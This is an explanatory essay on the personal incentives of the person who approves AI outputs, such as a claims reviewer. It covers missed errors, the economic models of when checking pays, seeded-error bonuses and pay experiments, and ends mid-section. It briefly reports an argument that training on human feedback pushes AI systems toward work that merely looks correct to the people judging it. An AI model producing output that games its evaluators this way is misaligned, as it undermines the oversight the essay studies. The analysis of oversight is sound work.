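# Incentives of the final human reviewer of AI output: who pays for a missed error, and who should check

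## What the final reviewer does and what a missed error costs them

Many organisations let an AI system prepare a decision and have a person approve it. The final reviewer is the person whose approval lets an AI output take effect, such as a radiologist who signs a report that software drafted or a programmer who merges code that an AI agent wrote. Lawmakers rely heavily on this person. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and several US states have written human review into their rules for AI in government. The safeguard works only if the reviewer tests what the system produced. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) warns policymakers not to assume that a person is exercising judgement just because they are present. Whether reviewers test outputs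 depends in part on what they personally stand to gain or lose.

### A claims reviewer and the people around her

In an invented case, a health insurer buys an AI system that reads each claim and recommends paying or denying it, with two lines of reasons. A claims reviewer sees the recommendation and clicks to approve or change it. Her employer expects a hundred claims a day, which leaves her about four minutes for each, but reading the medical file properly takes twenty. The AI is wrong on three claims in a hundred, and she cannot tell which three without opening files. If she approves every recommendation without opening a file, she meets her target and gets 97 claims right.

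Suppose one of the three is a scan that the policy covers but the AI recommends denying, and she approves the denial. The claimant now owes the bill. The insurer is the deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system in its work), and it keeps money it should have paid unless an appeal, a lawsuit or a regulator forces it to pay. The developer, the organisation that built the system, suffers only if the insurer notices enough errors to complain or change supplier. The reviewer loses nothing and is one claim closer to her target.

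If the AI instead recommends paying a claim that the policy excludes, and the reviewer misses the error, the insurer loses the money and the claimant has no reason to complain. The wrong payment affects the reviewer as little as the wrong denial did.

### Misses and needless overrides

A reviewer can make a mistake either by approving an incorrect AI output (a miss) or by rejecting or changing a correct one (a needless override).

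| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer approves it** | Correct approval: the insurer pays a valid claim, as the AI recommended | **Miss**: the insurer denies a valid claim, as the AI recommended |
| **The reviewer rejects or changes it** | **Needless override**: the AI recommended paying a valid claim and the reviewer denies it | Correct override: the AI recommended denying a valid claim and the reviewer pays it |

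Researchers who study how people use AI advice use other terms for these errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, draw the same four-way division, call the miss "overreliance" and describe it as the most frequent error in experiments. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the needless override "under-reliance".

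The table sorts results but leaves out checking effort, the time and attention a reviewer spends testing an output before approving it. A reviewer may correctly approve an output after twenty minutes with the file or without reading it. Raees and Papangelis make a similar objection to studies that measure only how often people agree with the AI, since agreement rises with the system's accuracy whether or not people distinguish good advice from bad. An insurer whose reviewer agrees with 99 of 100 recommendations has the same problem, because that reviewer could be a careful one who found one error and missed two, or a careless one who changed a single claim at random.

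### Why a miss is hard to see

A supervisor can spot delay the same day by counting the claims still waiting. An override is also visible, because the recorded decision differs from the recommendation, and someone may ask for an explanation. But a missed error looks the same in the record as a correct approval. It is discovered only if somebody reopens the case, and the person with the most reason to do so may be ill or not know they have the right to object.

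American insurance data suggest how narrow that channel is. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Customers appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. Internal appeals therefore reversed roughly one denial in a thousand. These figures cover all denials, with or without AI, and many of the denials were surely right, so the figures don't show how often reviewers made errors. But a reviewer who wrongly approved a denial could expect to hear nothing more about it. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of customers believed they had a legal right to take a denial further, to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Reviewers are even less likely to hear about a wrong payment, because the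 customer who received it has no reason to appeal.

In some work, nobody ever learns whether a decision was right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child maltreatment hotlines, where staff decide which reports to "screen in" and the outcome is visible only for those. If an AI recommends dropping a report and the worker agrees, no later observation can show that both were wrong. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of the human or the machine on the cases without outcomes.

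People may also disagree about whether an output was wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), discusses a hiring system whose supplier promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The output is unfair by the supplier's measure, but the employer's reviewer may judge it fair and approve it. Non-discrimination law may apply a third test. Whether the approval counts as a missed error depends on whose standard applies, and the reviewer has little reason to expect a penalty if nobody can establish that there was an error.

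### What the reviewer has at stake

A personal stake is what the reviewer personally gains or loses depending on whether the approved output is right. The claims reviewer's salary is no stake in this sense, because she earns it either way, and a bonus for speed is none either. Her stake could take several forms:

- **Legal liability.** An injured claimant might sue her, or a court might hold her to a professional duty of care.
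- **Discipline.** Her employer might warn or dismiss her, and in a licensed profession a board might suspend her licence.
- **Pay.** A bonus might depend on her accuracy.
- **Reputation.** Colleagues or customers might think less of her. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) reports that customers often do not know that an AI caused a problem with their claim and may assume that the adjuster did.
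- **Conscience.** She might feel bad about a patient who went without treatment.

All of these except conscience depend on somebody else finding the error and connecting it to her. The tracing probability is the chance that a miss is later discovered, multiplied by the chance that a discovered miss is attributed to the reviewer. Suppose somebody discovers one wrong denial in a hundred, and in one of every five discoveries the insurer looks up who approved the denial and holds her to account. The tracing probability is then 1 in 500. If a traced miss costs the reviewer a $2,000 bonus, each miss costs her $4 on average. Three outputs in a hundred are wrong, so approving a claim unread costs her an average of 12 cents, while opening the file takes her an extra sixteen minutes.

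The insurer could double the penalty, which would raise the reviewer's expected cost for each unread approval from 12 cents to 24. Or it could have a second person re-examine a random one in ten approved claims and charge any error to whoever approved it. If the second person catches every error, the tracing probability rises to at least 1 in 10, and the original $2,000 penalty gives each unread approval an expected cost of $6 or more. This calculation assumes that the reviewer weighs money and odds evenly, but she acts on her own guess at the tracing probability, and a penalty she has never seen anyone pay may deter her less than the calculation suggests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise observes that when programmers review AI-written code, a shallow review becomes the rational response once the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means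 to be careful.

Conscience is an attractive safeguard because it can work even when nobody traces an error to the reviewer, but she has to learn of the harm, or at least imagine it, and feel that she had a part in it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. A reviewer who believes her approval is a formality may feel much the same about a denied scan.

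### Sanction asymmetry

Penalties also steer reviewers by their differences. The term "sanction asymmetry" covers two comparisons, which are easy to run together.

A reviewer's incentives depend on how the penalties for a miss, a needless override and a delay compare. The claims reviewer hears about a late queue the same afternoon but almost never hears about a miss, so her employer in effect punishes slowness and lets misses go, whatever the rules in its handbook. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the incentives that undermine oversight. If the insurer instead dismissed people for a single miss and ignored overrides, a frightened reviewer would override whenever she had the slightest doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier note that such overcorrection harms the deployer, and it may also harm the people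 whose cases the reviewer wrongly changes.

The other comparison holds the harm constant and asks whether the reviewer followed the AI or overruled it. A reviewer can wrongly deny a claim for a scan by approving the AI's recommendation to deny it or by overruling its recommendation to pay. The claimant is equally badly off either way, but in the first case the reviewer can point to the AI's recommendation, while in the second she has to defend her own judgement. If her employer is harder on her in the second case, agreeing with the AI protects her whether or not it is right. Paperwork can have this effect even without a formal penalty. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they doubt they could explain their decision well.

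### Three reasons for a miss

Weak incentives do not explain every missed error. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A personal stake most directly affects the intention. Reviewers miss errors for at least three different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

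*The reviewer had no reason to check.* She could have found the error by opening the file, and she would have corrected it, but nothing she cared about depended on whether she checked. In this case, a larger stake in the outcome, a higher chance that a missed error is traced to her, or an easier way to check can help.

*She could not have found the error.* The file may lack the document that would have exposed it, or the mistake may lie in a specialty she never trained in. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI in fields where errors have serious consequences, draws on research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so checking can get harder as the AI improves and its errors become rarer. The remedies are better evidence, training or a different reviewer. Fining her would not make the errors easier to find.

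*She lacked the time or the authority to act.* Reviewing a hundred claims a day at twenty minutes each would take more than thirty hours. She could also spot the error but be unable to change a denial in the software, or find that a supervisor routinely restores the AI's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". The insurer has to fix this by providing staff, time and real authority. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, having another AI do the checking does not remove the time limit as long as a person remains accountable, because someone must verify that AI's work too, and the final reviewer is still a human with limited hours.

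Suppose a reviewer who missed an error had been offered a large reward for getting that one claim right, with nothing else changed. If she would then have caught the error, she had lacked a reason to check. If she would have missed it even with the reward, a free afternoon and full authority, she lacked the ability to catch it. Lack of time is harder to separate from lack of incentive. A reviewer whose next claim loads automatically after four minutes truly lacks time, but one who may take twenty minutes and lose her speed bonus is short of time because of an incentive her employer created.

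### Automation bias and the choice not to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms documented in research on older automation, in settings such as aviation: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. The AI Act names the bias and requires developers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to stay aware of it.

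From outside, automation bias looks the same as a reasoned decision not to check. In both cases the claims reviewer approves a wrong denial after a few seconds. A reviewer who has decided not to check knows that she has not looked at the file and has judged, perhaps correctly, that looking is not worth the effort. A reviewer with automation bias may think that she has checked. She may even open the file and read it in light of the AI's recommendation, noticing whatever supports a denial. Once errors have consequences for her, a reviewer who was saving effort should start opening files, but one who reads every file in light of the AI's recommendation may work harder and still agree with it.

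Researchers disagree about how much overreliance on AI is a choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat it as a strategic decision rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. They base this on maze-solving experiments in which people relied less on wrong answers when checking was easier or accuracy paid better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight on the human preference for mental shortcuts, but adds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The role of accountability suggests that incentives influence the bias too.

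Sensibly checking less can also turn into carelessness. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that operators become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Sterz and colleagues point out that attending to those other tasks makes sense when the system is reliable, but if nothing bad follows for long enough, the result may be what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A claims reviewer who began by sensibly skipping the easy files could end up unable to tell which files are easy, and a bonus for accuracy might then improve her checking less than it would have in her first week.

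### Who can approve and who has reason to check

The central question is whether the person with the power to approve also has the reason to check. At the invented insurer, the reviewer has the power, but others have the strongest reasons to check. The claimant has the strongest reason to check a denial but never sees the recommendation before it takes effect. The insurer has the strongest reason to check a payment but has set a pace too fast for anyone to do so. Economic models of this problem start from the same split. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives the worker and the institution separate gains and losses, so handing a task to the AI unchecked can benefit one and harm the other. The insurer could try to close the gap by making the reviewer bear part of the loss from a missed error. It could also leave her pay alone and verify the recommendations itself, with the staff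 and time this requires, or give claimants the evidence and a real chance to object before a denial takes effect.

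## Models of when a reviewer finds checking worthwhile

A reviewer who stands to lose something by missing an error may still find that checking isn't worth the effort. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this choice in several ways, and most of their models start from a comparison between the effort of a check and the sanction it is likely to prevent.

### The checking condition

Let p be the chance that an AI output is wrong, q the chance that a check finds the error, r the chance that a missed error is traced to the reviewer, L the penalty for a traced miss, and c the time and attention the reviewer needs for a check.

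If she approves an output unread, she expects to lose p × r × L, because the output has to be wrong and somebody has to trace the miss to her. If she checks it, she pays c for certain, but only an error that escapes the check can still hurt her, so her expected sanction falls to p × (1 − q) × r × L. The check therefore saves her p × q × r × L, and she comes out ahead when

p × q × r × L > c

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $2, the AI is wrong on 2% of outputs, a check finds 80% of errors, and a missed error has a 10% chance of being traced to her. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0016, so she has to make 625 checks, on average, to avoid one sanction. Those checks cost $1,250, and the sanction must exceed that amount for checking to be worthwhile.

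If the developer then improves the AI until it is wrong on only 0.2% of outputs, the reviewer needs 6,250 checks to avoid one sanction, and checking is worthwhile for her only if the sanction exceeds $12,500. If nobody traces misses, r is zero and no sanction is large enough. If half of all misses are traced to her and the AI is still wrong on 2% of outputs, any sanction above $250 is enough.

Suppose a miss costs the claimant and the insurer $500 between them. A check then prevents an average loss of $8 (2% × 80% × $500) for $2 of effort, so it is well worth making. But with a sanction of $1,000 and a tracing probability of 10%, the check saves the reviewer only $1.60 on average, so she skips it. Her gain from checking matches theirs only if r × L equals the harm, which here takes a sanction of $5,000.

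Checking can also expose the reviewer to penalties. Suppose she wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs she checks, and each needless override costs her $20. Since 98% of outputs are correct, this raises the expected cost of a check by 98 cents (98% × 5% × $20) to $2.98, and the sanction for a miss now has to exceed about $1,863 to make checking worthwhile. A reviewer who approves everything unread never pays the $20. Even a small penalty for needless overrides has a large effect because overrides are visible, so she pays for every one, while she is sanctioned for only one miss in ten.

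### Why a fully informed reviewer defers too often

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She earns a reward if the final answer is right and pays a penalty if it is wrong. Working out her own answer also costs her effort. She knows how likely the AI is to be right on the case in front of her, and how likely she is to be right herself. Comparing the expected payoffs of the two choices and rearranging gives a simple rule. She accepts the AI's answer when

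AI's accuracy ≥ her own accuracy − (effort cost ÷ total stakes)

Total stakes means the reward plus the penalty, which is the difference to her between being right and being wrong.

With a reward of $1, a penalty of $1 and an effort cost of 20 cents, the last term is 0.20 ÷ 2, or ten percentage points. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right 82% of the time, because accepting earns her an average of 64 cents and doing the work herself earns 60. The error rate rises from 10% to 18%. She has judged both accuracies correctly, so training her to judge the AI better would change nothing. The ten-point gap shrinks as the reward and penalty grow, but it disappears only if the effort cost is zero.

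Holstein and colleagues call this a structural misalignment, but whether the reviewer defers too often depends on whose losses are counted. Her own work would raise accuracy by eight percentage points, which is worth 16 cents at stakes of $2, less than the 20 cents of effort it takes. If a right answer were worth only $2 in total, she would be right to defer. She defers too often if other people lose more than she does. For example, if a wrong answer also costs a claimant $50, the eight points are worth another $4.

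The rule also assumes that somebody scores every answer. If only one in ten is scored, her expected stakes fall from $2 to 20 cents, the last term rises to 100 percentage points, and she accepts whatever the AI recommends.

To correct this, they propose a bonus for each right answer the reviewer works out herself, equal to her effort cost divided by her accuracy. In the example the bonus is about 22 cents, and with it she accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least as accurate as her own. Holstein and colleagues tested versions of this bonus in an experiment where participants openly chose between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem themselves. An insurer that sees only a click on "approve" cannot tell which claims its reviewer worked out herself, so it could not pay the bonus as designed.

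### Small differences in ability, large differences in checking

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi) models a worker who decides how much of a job to hand to an AI and how hard to check its output. The model separates the worker's payoff from the institution's. The institution usually has more at stake than she does, and only a fraction of her effort counts against its payoff.

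In the basic model, the reviewer's payoff is linear in the share of work she hands over, so she hands over either everything or nothing. She therefore follows one of three patterns, which are doing the job herself, handing it over and checking the result, or handing it over unchecked. Near the boundary between two patterns, a tiny difference in ability can move her from one to the other.

In the paper's illustrative example, a small difference in a worker's checking ability can lower the value of each job to the institution from about 7.1 units to about 5.6. The worker gets 75% of jobs right and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the institution, whose value is reduced by 30% of her effort. Doing a job herself takes 1.35 units of effort. If her checking ability is just below a threshold, she does the work herself, and the institution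 gets the higher value. If it is just above the threshold, she hands every job to the AI and checks so lightly that she catches one in eight of its errors, so the success rate falls to 68%. At the threshold she is equally well off either way. A worker who is worse at checking and finds the job slightly more tiring uses the AI without checking at all, and the institution gets 4.9 units per job.

A better AI can also leave the institution worse off. Suppose a worker is poor at checking and the job takes her one unit of effort. With the AI at 65%, she does the work herself, and the institution gets 7.2 units. With the AI at 70%, she delegates everything without checking, which gains her 0.3 units and loses the institution one unit. Giving the worker a larger share of the benefit from success helps with some workers and hurts with others, partly because the institution gives up that share. Paying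 directly for checking effort, where the institution can observe it, makes delegating and then checking attractive to more workers.

Most final reviewers do not have the choice that produces these jumps. The AI's output already exists when the claims reviewer opens her screen, and she can only decide whether to check it. In that part of the model, effort stays at zero until the worker is good enough for the first minute of checking to be worthwhile, and then rises gradually. The checking condition, applied to that first minute, sets the boundary. The jumps matter more for programmers or doctors who can still do the work without the AI. Even for them, the model exaggerates how abrupt the switch is, because the switch becomes smoother once handing over larger shares of a job gets harder.

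### The contracting paradox

Since misses are hard to trace, an employer might prefer to reward accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studied the cost of doing so in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best outcome, a firm may therefore rationally limit its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

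Suppose the insurer can see whether each final decision was right and pays the reviewer a reward for every right one. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims and a check corrects 80% of those errors, checking turns a wrong decision into a right one in 1.6% of cases. A check that costs the reviewer $2 is therefore worthwhile to her only if the reward exceeds $125. When she checks, 99.6% of her decisions are right, and the insurer pays the reward on all of them. It spends about $124.50 per claim to induce a $2 check, and nearly all of that money rewards her for decisions the AI had already got right.

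Checking is worthwhile whenever a miss does more than $125 of harm. But if the reward comes on top of normal pay, the insurer recovers its cost only when a miss costs it more than about $7,800. Between those two figures, checking is worthwhile but a sensible firm will not pay for it. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, this range becomes $1,250 to about $780,000.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a similar result from labour economics. Their worker chooses between high effort, which always produces good output, and minimal effort, which usually does. The firm sees the output but cannot write effort into the contract, and it cannot pay less than zero. To get high effort, it must pay at least the cost of the extra effort divided by the chance that minimal effort fails. If the extra effort costs the worker $2 and minimal effort fails 2% of the time, the wage for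 good output must be at least $100. The firm may therefore offer a low-paid job that requires little effort, even where a high-effort job would create more total value. Fahn and colleagues mainly assume that AI makes minimally acceptable work easier by more than it makes high-effort work easier, but they expect very similar results if AI instead raises the chance that minimal effort succeeds.

Bastani and Cachon's two remedies change terms in the checking condition. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues for making inspection faster or easier, which lowers c. The other remedy is an AI whose weak spots people can predict. Suppose all the errors fall in a tenth of claims, and the reviewer can recognise which claims these are. The AI is wrong on 20% of them, so a reward of $12.50 is enough to make checking worthwhile, and the insurer pays it on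 only a tenth of claims. The average cost per claim drops from $124.50 to about $1.20.

### Why cleverer accuracy pay does not easily escape

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yin, Su and Li (2026) asked whether a more sophisticated pay rule could avoid the problem. In their model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort finds more of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns. The firm sees only which outputs were correct and can base pay on that in almost any way, provided that more correct outputs never lower pay. For example, it could reward each correct output, use random spot checks, give a bonus for reaching an accuracy target or compare the reviewer with others.

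They proved two lower limits on the average pay needed to sustain a given level of effort when the error rate is p. If pay is linear, meaning that each right output adds a fixed amount, the average must be at least a constant divided by p. Under any rule of the permitted kind, it must be at least a constant times the logarithm of 1/p, provided the reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning that they value an uncertain payment at its average. Both limits grow without bound as p approaches zero, but the linear one grows much faster. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the linear limit rises tenfold and the logarithmic one by about 60%.

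The proof relies on the reviewer's small effect on accuracy. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, its output is 98% accurate without her, so her effort can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points. To make checking worthwhile for her, pay must rise with accuracy at a slope proportional to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. A linear rule has the same slope at every level of accuracy, and pay cannot be negative even at zero accuracy, so pay at near-perfect accuracy must be at least proportional to 1/p.

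The proof requires one rule to motivate the reviewer at every possible error rate, so the rule's slope at each level of accuracy must be at least a constant divided by the remaining error. Adding up those slopes gives the logarithm, even though a curved rule can stay low for most of the range and steepen only near the top.

The insurer's cost depends heavily on the ban on negative pay. If the insurer could fine the reviewer $125 for each miss, and always learned of misses, it could pay her $2.50 per claim. A reviewer who checks would lose an average of 50 cents in fines and $2 in effort, and would break even. The insurer's net cost would be $2 per claim. It would stay at $2 with a better AI, because the fine would rise to $1,250 while misses became ten times rarer. Motivating the reviewer with fines costs the firm less than using rewards, because it collects fines only on misses but pays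 rewards on almost every output.

The requirement that one rule work at every error rate also matters. Suppose the insurer knows that the error rate p is 2% and pays a bonus of about $220 if all 50 claims in a batch turn out right. A reviewer who checks every claim wins the bonus 82% of the time, and one who checks nothing wins it 36% of the time. Checking therefore raises her expected bonus by just enough to cover her $100 of effort, and the insurer pays an average of only about $3.60 per claim. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the insurer can switch to batches of 500 and a bonus of about $2,220, again paying about $3.60 per claim. If it keeps the old rule instead, checking a batch of 50 raises her expected bonus by less than $17 but still takes $100 of effort, so she stops checking.

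The logarithmic limit applies to a firm that sets a rule and leaves it in place while the AI improves. A firm that keeps adjusting its rule can do better in theory, but it has to know the AI's current error rate and establish whether every one of 500 decisions was right. Finding that out may require the same checking that the insurer hired the reviewer to do.

### Seeded errors with a bonus

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to stop rewarding accuracy on ordinary outputs. The firm places known mistakes among the outputs at random and pays a bonus each time the reviewer corrects one. Let s be the share of outputs that are seeded errors and b the bonus. A check finds a seeded error and earns the bonus with probability s × q, so it pays when

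s × q × b > c

If the insurer seeds errors in 5% of claims, and a check costs the reviewer $2 and finds 80% of errors, the bonus must exceed $50 per seeded error caught, whatever the AI's own error rate. At $50, the insurer pays an average of $2 per claim, which equals the cost of the check. If it seeded only 1% of claims, the bonus would have to exceed $250. The table compares the average cost to the insurer of each way of getting a $2 check.

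| Pay rule | AI wrong on 2% of outputs | AI wrong on 0.2% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for every right output | $124.50 | $1,249.50 |
| Bonus for an error-free batch, resized as the AI improves | about $3.60 | about $3.60 |
| Salary with a fine for every miss | $2 | $2 |
| Bonus for catching seeded errors | $2 | $2 |

The first three rows assume that the insurer learns for free whether each decision was right. With seeded errors, the insurer needs the right answer only for the items it planted, but it has to pay to make them and for the reviewer's time on them.

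The scheme works only if the reviewer cannot recognise the seeded items. Her incentive to check an output depends on how likely she thinks it is to be seeded, so seeds that stand out weaken her reason to check everything else. If she can distinguish seeds well enough that an ordinary claim seems to have a 1% chance of being one, the bonus has to exceed $250 to make her check it. If she can spot every seed before doing any work, she collects the bonuses and approves the rest unread.

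Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make convincing seeds. A firm can alter the AI's output, which is easy to do in bulk but may leave telltale signs. Or it can reuse genuine AI errors that people corrected in the past, which look natural but are in limited supply. Reused errors also include only those that somebody caught. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that seeded cases measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error the organisation seeded. A reviewer could learn to look for those kinds and still miss others.

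The insurer must also track needless overrides. The model leaves them out because its reviewer changes an output only after finding a real error. But a claim has only two possible decisions, so a reviewer could "catch" every seeded error by reversing every recommendation without reading it. At a $50 bonus, she would earn $2.50 per claim this way. With a $20 penalty for each needless override, she would lose far more than she earned. The penalty would also cost an honest reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs about 93 cents per check, so the bonus would have to rise to about $73, a figure that hardly changes as the AI improves.

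The reviewer also has to know the seeding rate and trust that the bonus is real. The firm has to be able to alter what she sees or have suitable past errors available, and it must stop any seeded error she misses from taking effect.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on real survey and protein data, but with simulated reviewers who chose their effort as the model prescribes. For the same statistical precision, combining seeded errors with a careful choice of which items to review cut the budget by about 80% on the survey data and about 70% on the protein data. The scheme would achieve these savings with real reviewers if they behaved as the model assumes.

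### How far the assumptions hold

In all these models, the reviewer knows more than she probably does in practice. She has to decide whether to check based on her belief about the AI's error rate, which may differ from the true rate. In the opening example, if she correctly believes that 2% of outputs are wrong, checking is worthwhile for her only when the sanction exceeds $1,250. If she believes that only 0.5% are wrong, the sanction must exceed $5,000.

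Reviewers are likely to misjudge how well an AI performs. According to *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people judge an AI's performance by human standards, which fit poorly because the AI has different strengths. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) centres its model on workers' misperception of AI capability, which affects how much effort they make and therefore whether a better AI improves the joint result. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, workers who overrate the AI delegate too much, while those who underrate it do more by hand and forgo some of its benefits. Seeded errors help here because the firm can announce the seeding rate, so the reviewer no longer has to guess how often the AI fails.

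Evidence for the assumption of rational choice is mixed. Holstein's rule shows that people can over-rely on AI without being biased, but not that this is why they do it. Some professionals rely on AI too little. Wharton reports a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which hundreds of radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they overlooked that both were often based on the same information. Someone trying only to save effort would have relied on the AI more.

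Yin and colleagues allowed for some departure from their model by simulating reviewers who responded only 25% to 75% as strongly to money as the firm expected. The scheme still beat the alternatives. But the simulated reviewers still calculated whether checking was worthwhile. A reviewer with automation bias might check more often for a bonus without catching many more errors.

That possibility affects q, the chance that a check finds an error, which the simple condition treats as fixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people verify the work of AI agents. With a standard display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The redesign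 therefore lowered c and left q unchanged. Reviewers would need less incentive to check, but their added confidence could lead them to stop looking too soon.

People can also work hard at the wrong check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some AI errors will be hard for people to spot because they do not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback pushes a system towards work that looks correct to the people judging it. If so, q would be lowest for the errors that matter most, and paying reviewers for more effort would do little to catch them.

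*Delegation and Verification Under AI* fitted its model to data from one clinician reading chest X-rays and inferred that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors, although checking took more than 60% as long as an unaided reading. With q that low, the sanction in the opening example would have to exceed about $10,750. But the estimate comes from 38 cases, and the clinician with the AI got just one more of them right than the AI alone. If the clinician had got one fewer right, the inferred catch rate would have been zero. The estimate illustrates how the model could be applied to such data, but it is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

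q also changes when the AI improves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox": if people keep their skills by dealing with AI failures, rarer failures give them less practice, and they must handle a larger share of cases without the AI's answer to keep those skills. For radiology, it estimates that share at more than nine cases in ten. If q falls from 80% to 40% while p falls from 2% to 0.2%, the sanction that makes checking worthwhile rises from $1,250 to $25,000, twice what it would be if only p had fallen.

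Gan and Gan find a related effect when an automated checker helps people look for errors. In their simulated organisation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But the organisation then stops paying for practice, and if the checker fails after working for a long time, staff at first find only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% under the weak checker. The organisation bears the full harm of every miss, so better incentives would not have changed its choice. Poor incentives make the problem worse. With a medium-quality checker, an organisation that bears all the harm detects 50% of errors when the checker fails, while one that bears 30% of the harm detects 23%.

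Even if a reviewer knows the odds, responds to them and can find the errors, her employer can take only a limited amount from her. Suppose the most she can lose, counting her bonus, her savings and the cost of finding another job, is $20,000. If a check costs $2 and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error has a 10% chance of being traced to her, no feasible sanction makes checking worthwhile for her once the AI is wrong on fewer than one output in 800. If every missed error is traced to her, that threshold falls to one in 8,000. An organisation can usually pay more than an employee can, and some economists model the liability of organisations instead. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to share liability between an AI's manufacturer and its user. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds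 that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system.

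## Experiments that pay reviewers for accuracy

If the checking condition describes real people, a reviewer should catch more errors when a right answer earns her more. Several research teams have tested this by paying people to judge AI outputs whose errors the researchers already knew. A bonus reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted in one experiment but made no measurable difference in a much larger one. In another, it led some people to do the steps of independent work without real effort. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the researchers paid people and how much extra effort could help.

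### Fifty cents a maze

The early evidence that money helps comes from the 2022 maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. In the fourth experiment, 114 online participants looked for the exits of hard mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, while the rest also saw its route highlighted on the maze.

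People accepted wrong answers less often when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was one cent. The paper shows the rates in a chart, and its statistical model estimates the difference at 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). The units appear to be log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, someone who accepted half of the AI's wrong answers with a one-cent bonus would accept about 28% of them with a 50-cent bonus (19% to 40% across the interval).

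Fifty cents per correct maze was generous. Other studies in the same paper paid $4 for 20 minutes, so eight correct mazes at the higher rate would have matched the base pay for a whole session. Every participant also experienced both rates, which made the bonus hard to ignore. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge gains against a reference point. Some of the difference may therefore come from people trying less hard when a maze was worth only a cent. A claims reviewer whose pay rule stays the same doesn't experience that contrast.

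The highlighted route made a bigger difference than the money. Its estimated effect in the model is 2.47, which would take someone from accepting half of the wrong answers to accepting about 8%. A wrong route ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the highlighting could see the mistake. In another experiment, a blue mark showed where the route crossed a wall. This made the error so obvious that the 15 people who saw the mark accepted no wrong answers, without needing a large bonus.

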